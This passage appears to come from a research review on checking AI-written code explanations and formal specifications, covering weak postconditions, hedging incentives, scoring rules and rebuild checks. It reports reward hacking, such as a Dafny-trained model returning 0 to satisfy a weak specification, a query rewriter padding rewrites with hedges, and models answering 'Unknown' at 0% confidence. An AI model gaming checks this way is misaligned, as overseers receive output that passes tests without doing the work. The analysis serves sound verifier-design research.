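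Descriptions were weaker for longer methods. When Claude saw only the code, its postconditions were complete for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines, 20.6% of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 7.6% of those with 40 or more. Readers probably want explanations most for the longest methods.

#### What the weak postconditions omitted

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions by GPT-5 or Claude had failed to reject a mutant. In 78% of them, the set constrained the return value too loosely, and in another 16% it left part of an object's state unconstrained. In the remaining 6%, a postcondition crashed on the mutant's output instead of rejecting it, a coding fault with no counterpart in prose. The missing information was often simple. In 34% of the cases, the method returned a single basic value, such as a number.

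One method calculates the straight-line distance between two points. Claude's postconditions required the result to be a floating-point number, non-negative, and zero exactly when the points are the same. They missed a mutant that starts the running sum at 1 instead of 0, because the wrong distance between two different points is still positive. The complete set of postconditions also included the formula. In prose, Claude's version would be "Returns a non-negative number that is zero only when the points coincide". This description leaves out the operation, but it doesn't sound evasive, and a counterexample check could derive several sensible tests from it, all of which would pass.

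In a second example, Claude left out the condition. A Java method checks whether an element of a web page has any child that is a block element or has an unknown tag. Claude wrote that the result is false if the element has no children, and that the element has a child if the result is true. The two statements are logically equivalent, and neither mentions blocks or tags. A verifier that scored the fraction of true claims would count them as two true claims.

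Specific claims risk being wrong. Of 50 incorrect sets by the same two models, 34% described behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. For a method whose comment said that it removed repeated and trailing underscores, Claude added that the result never starts with an underscore, which the comment does not state.

#### How far the figures carry over to explanations

The strict definition of completeness makes the outputs look vaguer than many of them are. If a set had a 95% chance of catching each of 24 mutants independently, it would catch all of them only about 29% of the time. Mutants of the same method tend to resemble one another, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a set that misses one obscure mutant still counts the same as `True`. For the same reason, the 81% that Endres and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is not evidence that GPT-5 is worse.

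The correctness figures also depend on the formal languages. Misuse of the notation caused 54% of the inspected errors, and an explainer writing in English can't make that mistake. Adding a short guide to the notation helped when the models had both code and comment. GPT-5's correct outputs rose from 52.0% to 76.7% and its complete ones from 29.8% to 40.0%. Claude's correct outputs rose from 65.0% to 81.4% and its complete ones from 23.7% to 28.3%. The share of correct outputs that were complete fell slightly, to about 52% for GPT-5 and 35% for Claude, so the guide did not make correct postconditions more informative.

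Some evidence suggests that the models could have been more informative if they had known what to rule out. While building the benchmark, Zhang and Zhai showed GPT-5-mini the mutants and asked for postconditions that would reject them. It produced complete sets for 276 of 531 sampled methods (52%). GPT-5, normally the stronger model, did so for 29.8% of methods when given the code and comment but no mutants. The comparison is loose because GPT-5-mini could also consult the whole repository and the two groups of methods were not identical. But the gap is large enough to suggest that inability was only part of the problem.

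### Weak specifications on smaller problems

Some benchmarks find less weakness. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write specifications in Lean for 189 small programming tasks. Each specification consists of a postcondition and a *precondition*, which states what the program requires of its input. The evaluation first tried to prove how each specification related to a reference specification. When that failed, it used tests, including deliberately wrong outputs that a good postcondition should reject.

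The evaluation showed that the postcondition was too weak in only 0.6% to 4.6% of outputs, depending on the model. For OpenAI's o3, one of the best models, 60.2% of postconditions passed this test, 1.8% failed, 14.9% remained undecided and 23.1% did not compile. Even if every undecided case were too weak, most of o3's postconditions that compiled would be strong enough. The tasks were easy to describe fully, with a median of nine lines of code and a 110-word description. The tests were fairly light, with a median of 12 negative cases per task, some of which tested the precondition rather than the postcondition.

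A precondition can also hide an omission. One task assumed that a number `k` was at most the number of distinct elements in a list. The model's precondition required `k` to be strictly smaller, so its specification didn't cover the case where the two were equal. Covering fewer inputs weakens a claim, just as constraining the output less does. An explanation of `f` that began "For `k` of 1 or more" would be true but would omit the one case that most readers would get wrong.

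Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave newer models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust, and could revise them using feedback on a few sample cases. Hidden tests then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the hidden tests came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions. (Ye and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both call a postcondition sound if it rejects wrong outputs and complete if it accepts right ones, which reverses the usage above.)

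Scores fell once the specifications had to reject something:

| Model | Accepts everything valid | Also rejects everything invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that passed every acceptance test accepted something they should have rejected. Some of them accepted invalid inputs, which is a different fault from saying too little about the output. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted 87.8% of correct outputs and rejected 76.6% of incorrect ones. Gemini's averaged about 89% on both measures, so capable models don't inevitably write weak postconditions.

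In one problem, the program must pair up a range of integers so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only forbids pairs in which both numbers are even. Every correct answer satisfies it, but it also allows the pair 3 and 6. Another problem asks for four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required a rectangle made from the available sticks, but not the one with the smallest ratio. The postcondition from Kimi K2.6, an open model, required only two pairs of equal lengths and didn't check that the sticks were in the input.

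A model may be able to solve a problem even when it describes the solution badly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and asked it to write an ordinary Python solution to each. It solved 153 of them (81.8%). The faulty specifications included some that were too strict or did not compile, so this figure isn't specific to weak ones.

The same study tested whether a language-model judge would catch the faults. GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications with access to the problem statement and a few test cases. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the hidden tests, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. A judge with this error rate would remove most of the faulty specifications, but training could still favour the kinds of fault it tends to miss. The faulty specifications include both weak and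 overly strict ones, so the results don't show how well the judge recognises vagueness.

### Training programs against a weak specification

Work on generating code shows more clearly what happens when training optimizes against a weak specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each of the 618 training tasks contained a description, a formal specification and an empty function for the model to fill in. A program received a reward of 1 if the verifier proved that it met the specification, 0.1 if it compiled but the proof failed, and 0 otherwise. An additional check gave no reward to programs that altered the specification or switched off verification.

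The average reward on separate validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks, which the system had logged throughout training. One was a packing problem whose postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model's entire solution was

```dafny
result := 0;
```

The verifier correctly accepted this program because 0 is at least 0. In another task, the specification included a helper function that already calculated the required area, and the model just called it. During training, the logged answers became shorter and came to repeat the same templates.

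Tan then used a language model to select tasks whose specifications were faithful, revealed little of the solution, and were not too easy. In training on these tasks, validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The lower scores don't show how much of the original gain came from exploiting weak specifications, because the new tasks also came from more sources, were harder by design, and used a different answer format. The original diagnosis was also based on only five tasks.

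The specifications in this experiment were fixed and the model wrote the programs, so it is an example of a reward hack, but not of a model learning to write vague descriptions. It does show why relying on a vague description is risky. If a developer's only description of the packing program were "returns a non-negative number", a program that always returned 0 would fit it.

### Whether training makes explanations vaguer

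PostcondBench shows that models write weak but correct descriptions even when they aren't rewarded for it. It does not show that training causes this, because Zhang and Zhai evaluated only finished models. The same is true of VERINA and Verus-SpecGym. An initial search found no experiment that trains a code explainer against a counterexample check and tracks how vague its explanations become.

The benchmark results make the effect plausible. Reinforcement learning works with the text a model already produces. Correct but incomplete postconditions made up 42% of all Claude's outputs and 23% of GPT-5's, and a check that looks only for errors would reward these as much as complete ones. GPT-5 wrote at least one complete set of postconditions in five attempts for 44.6% of methods, compared with 25.5% on a single attempt, so a reward that recognised completeness would often have had a better output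 to reinforce.

Training an explainer against a check for errors might make it accurate before it becomes vague. SpecRL, described in a later section, avoids part of the risk of vagueness with a rule against trivial specifications. To find out what happens without such a rule, researchers could train two copies of an explainer on the same programs, one with only a counterexample check and one with the check plus a reward for informativeness. They would need to measure how many mutants the correct explanations rule out throughout training, because the pass rate rises both when an explainer becomes more accurate and when it becomes more vague.

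## Hedged claims and honest uncertainty

A tool can test a weak postcondition as written, because the postcondition specifies exactly which outputs are allowed. A hedged sentence often can't be tested until someone decides what would count as evidence against it. E ("May remove duplicates and typically returns up to `k` items") contains two hedges, and refuting each would take different evidence.

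### What would refute a hedge

The sentence "`f` may return `None`" claims that at least one input leads to `None`. It is false, because the only `return` statement in `f` returns a slice of a list, but no finite number of tests can establish this if the possible inputs are unlimited. One run that returned `None` would prove the claim, while refuting it takes a method that covers every input, such as a proof or a type checker. By contrast, a single run can refute a firm claim such as "returns `None` when `xs` is empty".

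Random tests can show that an outcome is rare. If 1,000 random inputs never produce `None`, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs do. But rare inputs are often the ones a reader most needs to know about. Requiring an example with every "may" is more useful, because the explainer then has to name an input that produces `None`, and the verifier can run it. This works only if "may" means that the outcome occurs for some input. If it means only that the description permits the outcome, as in the literal reading of E, nothing can refute the claim.

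"Typically" makes a claim about frequency, so one exception doesn't refute it. Checking it requires a set of representative inputs and a minimum share of them that counts as typical. For `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2], `f` returns exactly `k` items when `k` is 1, 2 or 3, which is three of the five tests with `k` from 0 to 4, but only three of the 21 with `k` from 0 to 20. The choice of tests can therefore determine whether "typically returns `k` items" passes.

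Alternatives are easier to test. "Sorts or filters the list" is false if the program ever returns something that is neither a sorted copy nor a selection of the original elements in their original order. But each added alternative makes a counterexample harder to find. For the same `xs`, sorting in ascending order allows one output and filtering allows 14, so the sentence allows 15. A allows exactly one output for each `k`.

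A description can also mention a condition without naming it, as in "returns all or part of the list, depending on the input". The phrase "depending on the input" is false only if the output never changes, so it is true of almost every useful function. The claim "raises `KeyError` if the key is missing" does name its condition. It tells the reader when to expect the error, and a verifier can reject it if a call with a missing key doesn't raise `KeyError`.

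### A search engine that learned to hedge

Hedging by alternatives has been measured in video search. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries for a short-video platform, using the query and the last video the user watched. Nobody can say what the ideal rewrite is, so the reward comes from the platform's own relevance model. The reward is higher if that model rates the rewrite as relevant to videos that users tended to click, and lower if it rates the rewrite as relevant to videos that users ignored or to random ones.

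During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer every week while the reward kept improving. The team found that the model had learned to append clauses naming several things the user might want. According to Wen and colleagues, the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to text that shared words with a video, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones. Naming more topics therefore raised the scores for clicked videos and hardly affected those for ignored ones. The system also cut rewrites off at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring them, so exceeding the limit did not lower the reward.

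The team added a small penalty for length and another for reaching the limit. Together they reduce the reward of a 30-token rewrite by about 3%. To test the change, they trained two models on the same week of data:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

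The penalty shortened the rewrites, but Wen and colleagues did not count hedges before and after, so we don't know how much it affected hedging. The last row also complicates their account. If extra topics were raising relevance to clicked videos, shorter rewrites should have scored lower on that measure, but they scored higher. Each condition had only one model, so the difference could be due to chance.

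*LongTraceRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that answers questions about long documents. When every response could earn an additional rubric-based reward, including those with wrong answers, training pushed the model towards listing plausible names from the text. The average benchmark score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the reward.

### When hedging pays

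Whether an explainer should hedge depends on what the verifier pays for a hedge. Let a firm claim earn 1 if it is true and lose $c$ if it is false, and let a hedged version earn $h$ either way. If the explainer believes that the claim has probability $q$ of being true, committing to it earns $q - c(1-q)$ on average. This is more than $h$ when

$$q > \frac{h + c}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the explainer should commit only if its confidence is above 75%. The table shows this break-even confidence for other values.

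| Loss for a false claim | Hedge counts as false (h = −c) | Hedge earns nothing (h = 0) | Hedge earns half (h = 0.5) | Hedge counts as true (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| c = 1 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| c = 4 | 0% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| c = 20 | 0% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

If a hedge counts as fully true, committing to a claim never raises the expected score, whatever the penalty, but if a hedge counts as false, committing raises it at any confidence above zero. The rules for untestable claims discussed earlier can therefore push the explainer to hedge always or never. The column for $h = 0$ also applies to leaving a claim out. In the earlier document-testing example, where a pass added 1 point and a failure subtracted 20, a claim was worth making only if the explainer was at least 95% sure.

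These figures assume that the verifier detects every false claim. If it misses half of them, and each missed claim earns 1, a false claim earns 0 on average when $c = 1$. The break-even confidence for $h = 0.5$ then falls from 75% to 50%, so a careless verifier encourages bolder claims, including false ones.

Another defect of a fixed reward for hedging is that it gives the same score to a plausible hedged claim and a nonsensical one. "May return a photograph" would also get 0.5. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) avoids this for factual questions by making the reward depend on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer scores 5, or 3.5 if the model marks it as uncertain. A wrong answer scores −2, or 0 if marked. Marking an answer raises its expected score when the model's confidence is below about 57%, and a marked answer still scores higher if it is right than if it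 is wrong.

#### What happens in training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the case $h = 0$ by letting models answer "I don't know". They trained a small model on logic puzzles, each time with a different penalty from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model almost always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers to under 2%. The models trained with these penalties declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones, so they had learned to decline selectively.

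At a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether. Under the formula, it should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 95%, but a model still learning to solve the puzzles may rarely be that confident. Once it declines every puzzle, every response earns the same reward and training stops. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

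On harder mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model declined about a third of the questions. Telling an already trained model about the penalty was much less effective. Eleven leading models, mostly from 2025, rarely declined a question even when the prompt set the penalty at 100.

GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. In the earlier example of three passing explanations and one failing one, the weights would be the same whether the failure cost 1 or 100, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty's size affects the weights only if a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals together. Such groups were rare in the paper's experiments and became rarer during training.

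They wanted a model that takes a required confidence level from the prompt and declines to answer when its own confidence is lower. With the usual division, the model behaved almost identically at every level. Without it, and with a schedule that kept large penalties from destabilizing training, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions when the prompt required 10% confidence and 49% when it required 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model could only answer or decline, whereas an explainer can weaken a sentence in many ways.

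### When a hedge is the accurate description

Some programs behave differently from one run to the next. If two threads write to the same log, the order of the lines can depend on timing. A function that calls an outside service may fail when the service is down. The C standard places no requirements on what a program does after a signed integer overflows, so a test result from one compiler may not appear with another.

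If `f` collected the distinct elements in a Python set instead of a list, the order of strings in its output could also change between runs. The hedge "The order may vary between runs" would then be correct, and any firm statement of the order would be false for some runs. The verifier could confirm the hedge by running the program repeatedly and seeing two different orders, but seeing only one would not refute it.

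"May" can also express the explainer's own uncertainty. "May return an empty list when `k` is 0" implies that the result of `f` varies, when it is fixed and the explainer hasn't worked it out. "The result for `k` = 0 is uncertain and should be tested" would be more honest and would show the reader what to check.

A penalty for hedging words cannot distinguish these cases. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses such a penalty when training an image-captioning model. The system counts phrases like "possibly", "appears" and "may be", allows more of them in longer captions, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one beyond the allowance. Five extra hedges cut it by about 39%. The allowance leaves room for some natural uncertainty. Without it, an explainer could raise its reward by deleting "may" from a sentence about thread timing, which would make the sentence false, or by stating as fact something it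 believes with 60% confidence.

Some automatic judges already penalize hedging without being told to. A *reward model* is trained on people's preferences to score text. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the reward models tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. If such a judge scored a hedge at −0.5 with $c = 1$, the explainer would maximize its expected score by asserting anything it rated more than 25% likely.

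*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that developers are more likely to accept insecure code if the model is confident about it.

### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of choosing between a firm claim and a hedge, the explainer can attach a probability to the claim. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring such probabilities in which honesty gives the best average result. The best-known example is the Brier score. If the explainer states probability $u$, and $y$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the penalty is $(u - y)^2$. For an explainer whose real confidence is $q$, the average penalty is

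$$q(1-u)^2 + (1-q)u^2 = (u-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The explainer controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $u = q$. Suppose the explainer assigns a 60% probability to the claim that `f` returns all the distinct elements when `k` is 0.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
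| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Claiming certainty costs the most, and stating 50% costs slightly more than being honest.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this behavior in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small model trained only on the Brier score answered almost none of the questions correctly, and some models gave responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

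*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) remedies this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. The reward is then $y - (u-y)^2$, and an honest model earns $q^2$ on average, so it always gains by finding an answer more likely to be right. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes $q(2q-1)$, which is negative below 50% confidence, and the model does better to give up on hard questions. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, doubling the penalty cut accuracy on the hardest questions from 20.3% to 9.6%. On another dataset accuracy hardly changed, so the incentive to give up does not always take effect.

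This combined reward is closely related to the break-even rule. Consider a reader who relies on a claim only if the stated probability exceeds some threshold $t$, gaining $1-t$ if the claim is true and losing $t$ if it is false. Averaged over readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gain is

$$\int_0^u (y - t)\,dt = uy - \frac{u^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[y - (u-y)^2\right]$$

which is half the combined reward. He and colleagues prove this relation, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of averaging to build its training reward. A stated probability therefore serves cautious and bold readers alike, whereas a fixed penalty suits only one level of caution.

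Longer texts need a probability for each claim. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to end every sentence of a factual answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model judged the sentences, and the reward used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. On biographies, a subject outside the training data, the average Brier penalty was 0.101 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.166 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.212 when the researchers only prompted the original model for its confidence. They name code generation as a task for future work.

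### Questions the verifier sets

Proper scoring rewards an explainer for stating its confidence honestly, but the explainer can still choose easy claims. An honest explainer that is 99% sure that "`xs` is a list" expects a Brier penalty of about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the claim about `k` = 0. Adding a point for correctness still favors the easy claim, with an expected reward of 0.98 against 0.36 for the useful one. If the verifier averages rewards over claims, the explainer maximizes its reward by leaving the useful claim out. Summing the rewards gives it a reason to include that claim, but also to add as many trivial ones as possible.

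LoVeC's reward has the same gap, because the model writes the sentences it then scores. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness and report that the answers became neither shorter nor less accurate. They also tested the models on fixed texts, where the models could choose only the confidence scores, not the claims. The average penalty on biographies was 0.085, but this setting tests confidence in someone else's writing.

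When checking explanations of code, the verifier can choose the questions, so the explainer doesn't control what it is tested on. After the explanation is written, the verifier picks inputs, runs the program on them, and sets questions about the results. A second model answers using only the explanation and gives a probability for each answer. The explainer's reward depends on that model's Brier score. Leaving out a difficult case doesn't prevent the verifier from testing it.

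For `f`, the verifier might take `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2] and ask one yes-or-no question for each `k` from 0 to 4, including whether `f` returns an empty list at `k` = 0. The table assumes the second model follows the explanation perfectly and answers 50% when it has no information.

| Explanation | Penalty at k = 0 | Penalty at each other k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with "the result for k = 0 is uncertain" added | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
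| B | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An all-or-nothing check for errors would pass A, C and the hedged version of B, and fail only the unhedged B. Here the honest hedge lowers the score a little, the confident error lowers it more, and the vague description scores lowest.

The verifier needs to ask about edge cases more often than they occur at random. If it drew `k` evenly from 0 to 99, only about one question in 100 would concern `k` = 0, and B's average penalty would fall to 0.01. It also has to keep the questions hidden until the explanation is complete, or the explainer could answer only those and omit everything else. D would do as well as A if the second model could interpret Python slices correctly, so these questions don't discourage line-by-line paraphrase.

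Research on code already uses questions whose answers a computer can check. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), the researchers ask a model how confident it is that a program will pass all its tests, then run the tests. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates which parts of a generated program are likely to need repair, and uses hidden tests to verify the repairs in its training data. Both papers study confidence in model-written code, so they don't show whether the same training would work for explanations.

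## Line-by-line paraphrase and checks that rebuild the code

C avoids contradiction by leaving out almost everything. D restates every line of `f`, so it contains every detail of the function's behaviour, including the odd result when `k` is 0, but it never mentions that the function removes duplicates or keeps the last few elements. A counterexample check is unlikely to find an error in D either, because the explainer only has to translate each statement, not work out what the statements do together.

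C will fail a rebuild check, in which a second model writes a program from the explanation alone. D passes this check too, and more reliably than many explanations that people would rather read.

### How `f` fares in a rebuild check

The second model can reproduce `f` almost word for word from D. B ("Returns the last k distinct elements") leaves it several choices. The table shows how often programs based on three readings of B agree with `f` when `xs` is [3, 1, 3, 2] and `k` runs from 0 to 4.

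| How the second model implements B | Agreement with `f` |
|---|---|
| Orders elements by first appearance and returns an empty list at `k` = 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Orders elements by first appearance and returns the slice `[-k:]` | 5 of 5 |
| Orders elements by last appearance | 1 of 5 |

The first program follows B and fails because `f` does something else at `k` = 0. The second passes by accident because the second model made the same mistake as whoever wrote `f`, so the check would accept B despite its error. The third fails because B doesn't specify the order.

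A passes as reliably as D, but to write A the explainer has to notice the quirk. Suppose it writes eight explanations of `f`. Four are paraphrases like D, which all pass. The other four state the purpose, two as A and two as B, and one of the Bs passes by accident. The mean reward is 0.875, so the paraphrases score 0.125 above it and the other four average 0.125 below it. Training therefore makes paraphrase more likely, because the explainer can paraphrase any program without understanding it. A check for errors favours vagueness for the same reason.

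Measuring informativeness more precisely wouldn't help, because A and D allow the same input-output pairs. A reward for the number of mutants an explanation rules out would also give them the same score.

### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed rebuilding as a way to evaluate models without descriptions written by people. A forward model $M$ describes a piece of code $x$ in words, $y$. A backward model $M^{-1}$ then writes new code $\hat{x}$ from $y$. The score is the average similarity between the new code and the original:

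$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right]\right]$$

In most experiments, the similarity was 1 if the new code passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. The team estimated the average similarity from three descriptions of each piece of code, rebuilding the code once from each description. The same model wrote the descriptions and rebuilt the code. When rebuilding, it was also given the code around the gap it had to fill.

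The scores closely followed the models' ordinary coding scores, with a correlation of 0.96 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. That made them useful for comparing models, but a high score may reflect skill in writing code as much as skill in describing it.

Allamanis and colleagues point out that a forward model could ignore its instructions and repeat the code, which the backward model could then copy for a perfect score. They thought ordinary models were unlikely to do this, but warned that the behaviour could arise naturally in a model trained to maximise the score. A filter could reject explanations that contain long stretches of code, but it wouldn't catch D, which carries the same information in English.

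#### Limiting the length

The experiments limited descriptions to 128 characters, to make models compress what they had understood and to deny wordier models an advantage. The limit would also make it harder to recite the code, but not when the code is short, like the body of `f`, which takes only 80 characters. A second experiment used pieces of code, 32 to 384 characters long, from real projects, so some would have fitted within the limit whole.

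The limit also doesn't favour A over D. Both are too long, with A at 151 characters and D at 137, and the explainer can shorten D to "Appends each x in xs to out if absent, then returns out[-k:]", which is about 60 characters. The limit should work better on long functions, because a paraphrase grows with every line, while a statement of purpose doesn't have to.

#### Subtracting what the second model could guess

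Sometimes the backward model can fill the gap without any description. If the surrounding code includes the function name `is_palindrome`, for instance, it can guess the rest. Allamanis and colleagues therefore also ran the backward model with an uninformative comment, such as "TODO: Implement.", and subtracted that score from the first one. They call the difference the *forward lift*:

$$L(x) = \text{RTC}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\epsilon)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right]$$

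where $\epsilon$ is the uninformative comment. The table gives their results on HumanEval. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Model | Score with the description | Score without it | Forward lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
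| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |

These models are long out of date, but comparing them is still useful. On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* had almost the same score, yet Nano's descriptions added less than 4 points to what it could guess without them, while PaLM 2-S*'s added nearly 10. On 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects, the average lift was 7.0 points for Nano and 21.5 for Gemini Pro. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that the lift was smaller on HumanEval because its function names and signatures already reveal much of the answer.

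The lift exposes descriptions that add nothing, but it doesn't penalise paraphrase, since D adds as much as any description can. As a training reward it would change even less. The score without a description depends only on the program, so every explanation of that program loses the same amount, $b$. GRPO compares explanations of the same program with one another, and

$$\frac{(r_i - b) - \text{mean}(r - b)}{\text{standard deviation}(r - b)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

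so the update is the same with or without the subtraction. The lift could still help a designer choose training programs, by identifying those that the second model can rebuild unaided.

Paraphrase occurred in this study without any training to encourage it. Allamanis and colleagues found that Gemini Pro often described low-level operations instead of the underlying logic, especially for short pieces of code. Such a paraphrase passes reliably only if it is complete. In their example, the code updates a count of recently seen items once a window is full. One description listed the operations but left out the condition that the window must be full, and the rebuilt code failed. Another explained that the code discards the oldest element when the window is full, and the rebuilt code passed.

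### Grading students by rebuilding their code

The best evidence of how a rebuild check treats paraphrase comes from programming courses, where teachers set "Explain in Plain English" questions that show students a short function and ask what it does. Smith and Zilles tried to automate the marking in *Code Generation Based Grading* (2023). They prompted GPT-4 to write a function from each student's answer, then ran it on a set of tests. An answer scored 1 if the function passed every test and 0 otherwise.

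They applied this to 6,380 answers to 42 past exam questions from an introductory Python course. Teaching assistants, usually two per answer, had already marked them. To get the mark, an answer had to be correct, unambiguous and high-level, meaning that it described the code's purpose rather than going through it line by line.

Smith and Zilles measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

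$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.58, which by convention counts as moderate. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.58 would mean that the two methods agreed on 79% of the answers. Generating five functions per answer and taking a majority vote gave the same kappa.

Most disagreements were cases in which the automatic grader accepted an answer that people had rejected. The worst questions were about very short functions, such as this one:

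```python
def foo(lst):
    return sum(lst)/len(lst)
```

Teaching assistants gave no mark to a student who wrote that the function returns the sum of the list divided by its length, because the answer didn't mention an average. That answer passed the automated check because GPT-4 turned it into a correct function. The same problem occurred with functions that return an absolute value or the larger of two numbers.

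Agreement was much better on some longer functions, with a kappa above 0.8 for one that sums the positive numbers in a list. Smith and Zilles suggest this is because such code is too complex to describe line by line and follows patterns the course had taught. The first reason wouldn't apply to a language model, which can paraphrase a loop as easily as a single line.

The students also had little reason to exploit the grader, because they had written their answers for human markers and knew from homework and quizzes that those markers wanted the code's purpose. The study therefore shows that a rebuild check accepts low-level descriptions, but not how many a model would write if it were rewarded for passing that check. The number could be far higher, because training would reinforce whatever passed.

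The grader also rejected some good answers. One function returns the part of a string between two characters, its parameters `y` and `z`. When students wrote that it returned the substring between y and z, GPT-4 often looked for the letters "y" and "z", because it had seen the answer but not the parameters. Giving the second model the function's signature, as SONAR does, would prevent this mistake, but it also helps the model guess what a description leaves out.

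### Counting segments

If a rebuild check can't distinguish D from A, we need another measure that can. In *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) tried counting how many parts of the code an explanation describes. They gave GPT-4o a function and a student's explanation, and asked it to divide the explanation into segments and match each one to the lines it described. A line-by-line explanation should produce many segments, and a statement of purpose should produce one that covers the whole function.

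The explanations came from 841 engineering students answering eight questions in their first programming course. Two researchers labelled 200 answers to each question as line-by-line, purpose-focused or incorrect. The method agreed with the human labels 81% of the time when it counted answers with more than two segments as line-by-line. Guessing would have agreed about half the time, which makes the kappa 0.61.

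A cut-off of one segment should have been the natural choice, but at first it gave only 68%. GPT-4o had counted phrases such as "defines a function that takes an array" as separate segments, and removing those raised the figure to 81%. The number of segments still varied so widely within each kind of answer that the two kinds overlapped, and no cut-off could have separated them cleanly.

An error rate of 19% may be acceptable for giving students feedback, which is what Smith and colleagues had in mind. As a training reward, the count would have more serious problems. An explainer could lower it by running the steps of D together:

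> "Returns the slice from −k of the list formed by appending each x in xs that is not already in it."

This is still a paraphrase, but a segmenting model could easily match it to the whole function as a single segment. If the model split it instead, training would favour wording that produced fewer splits.

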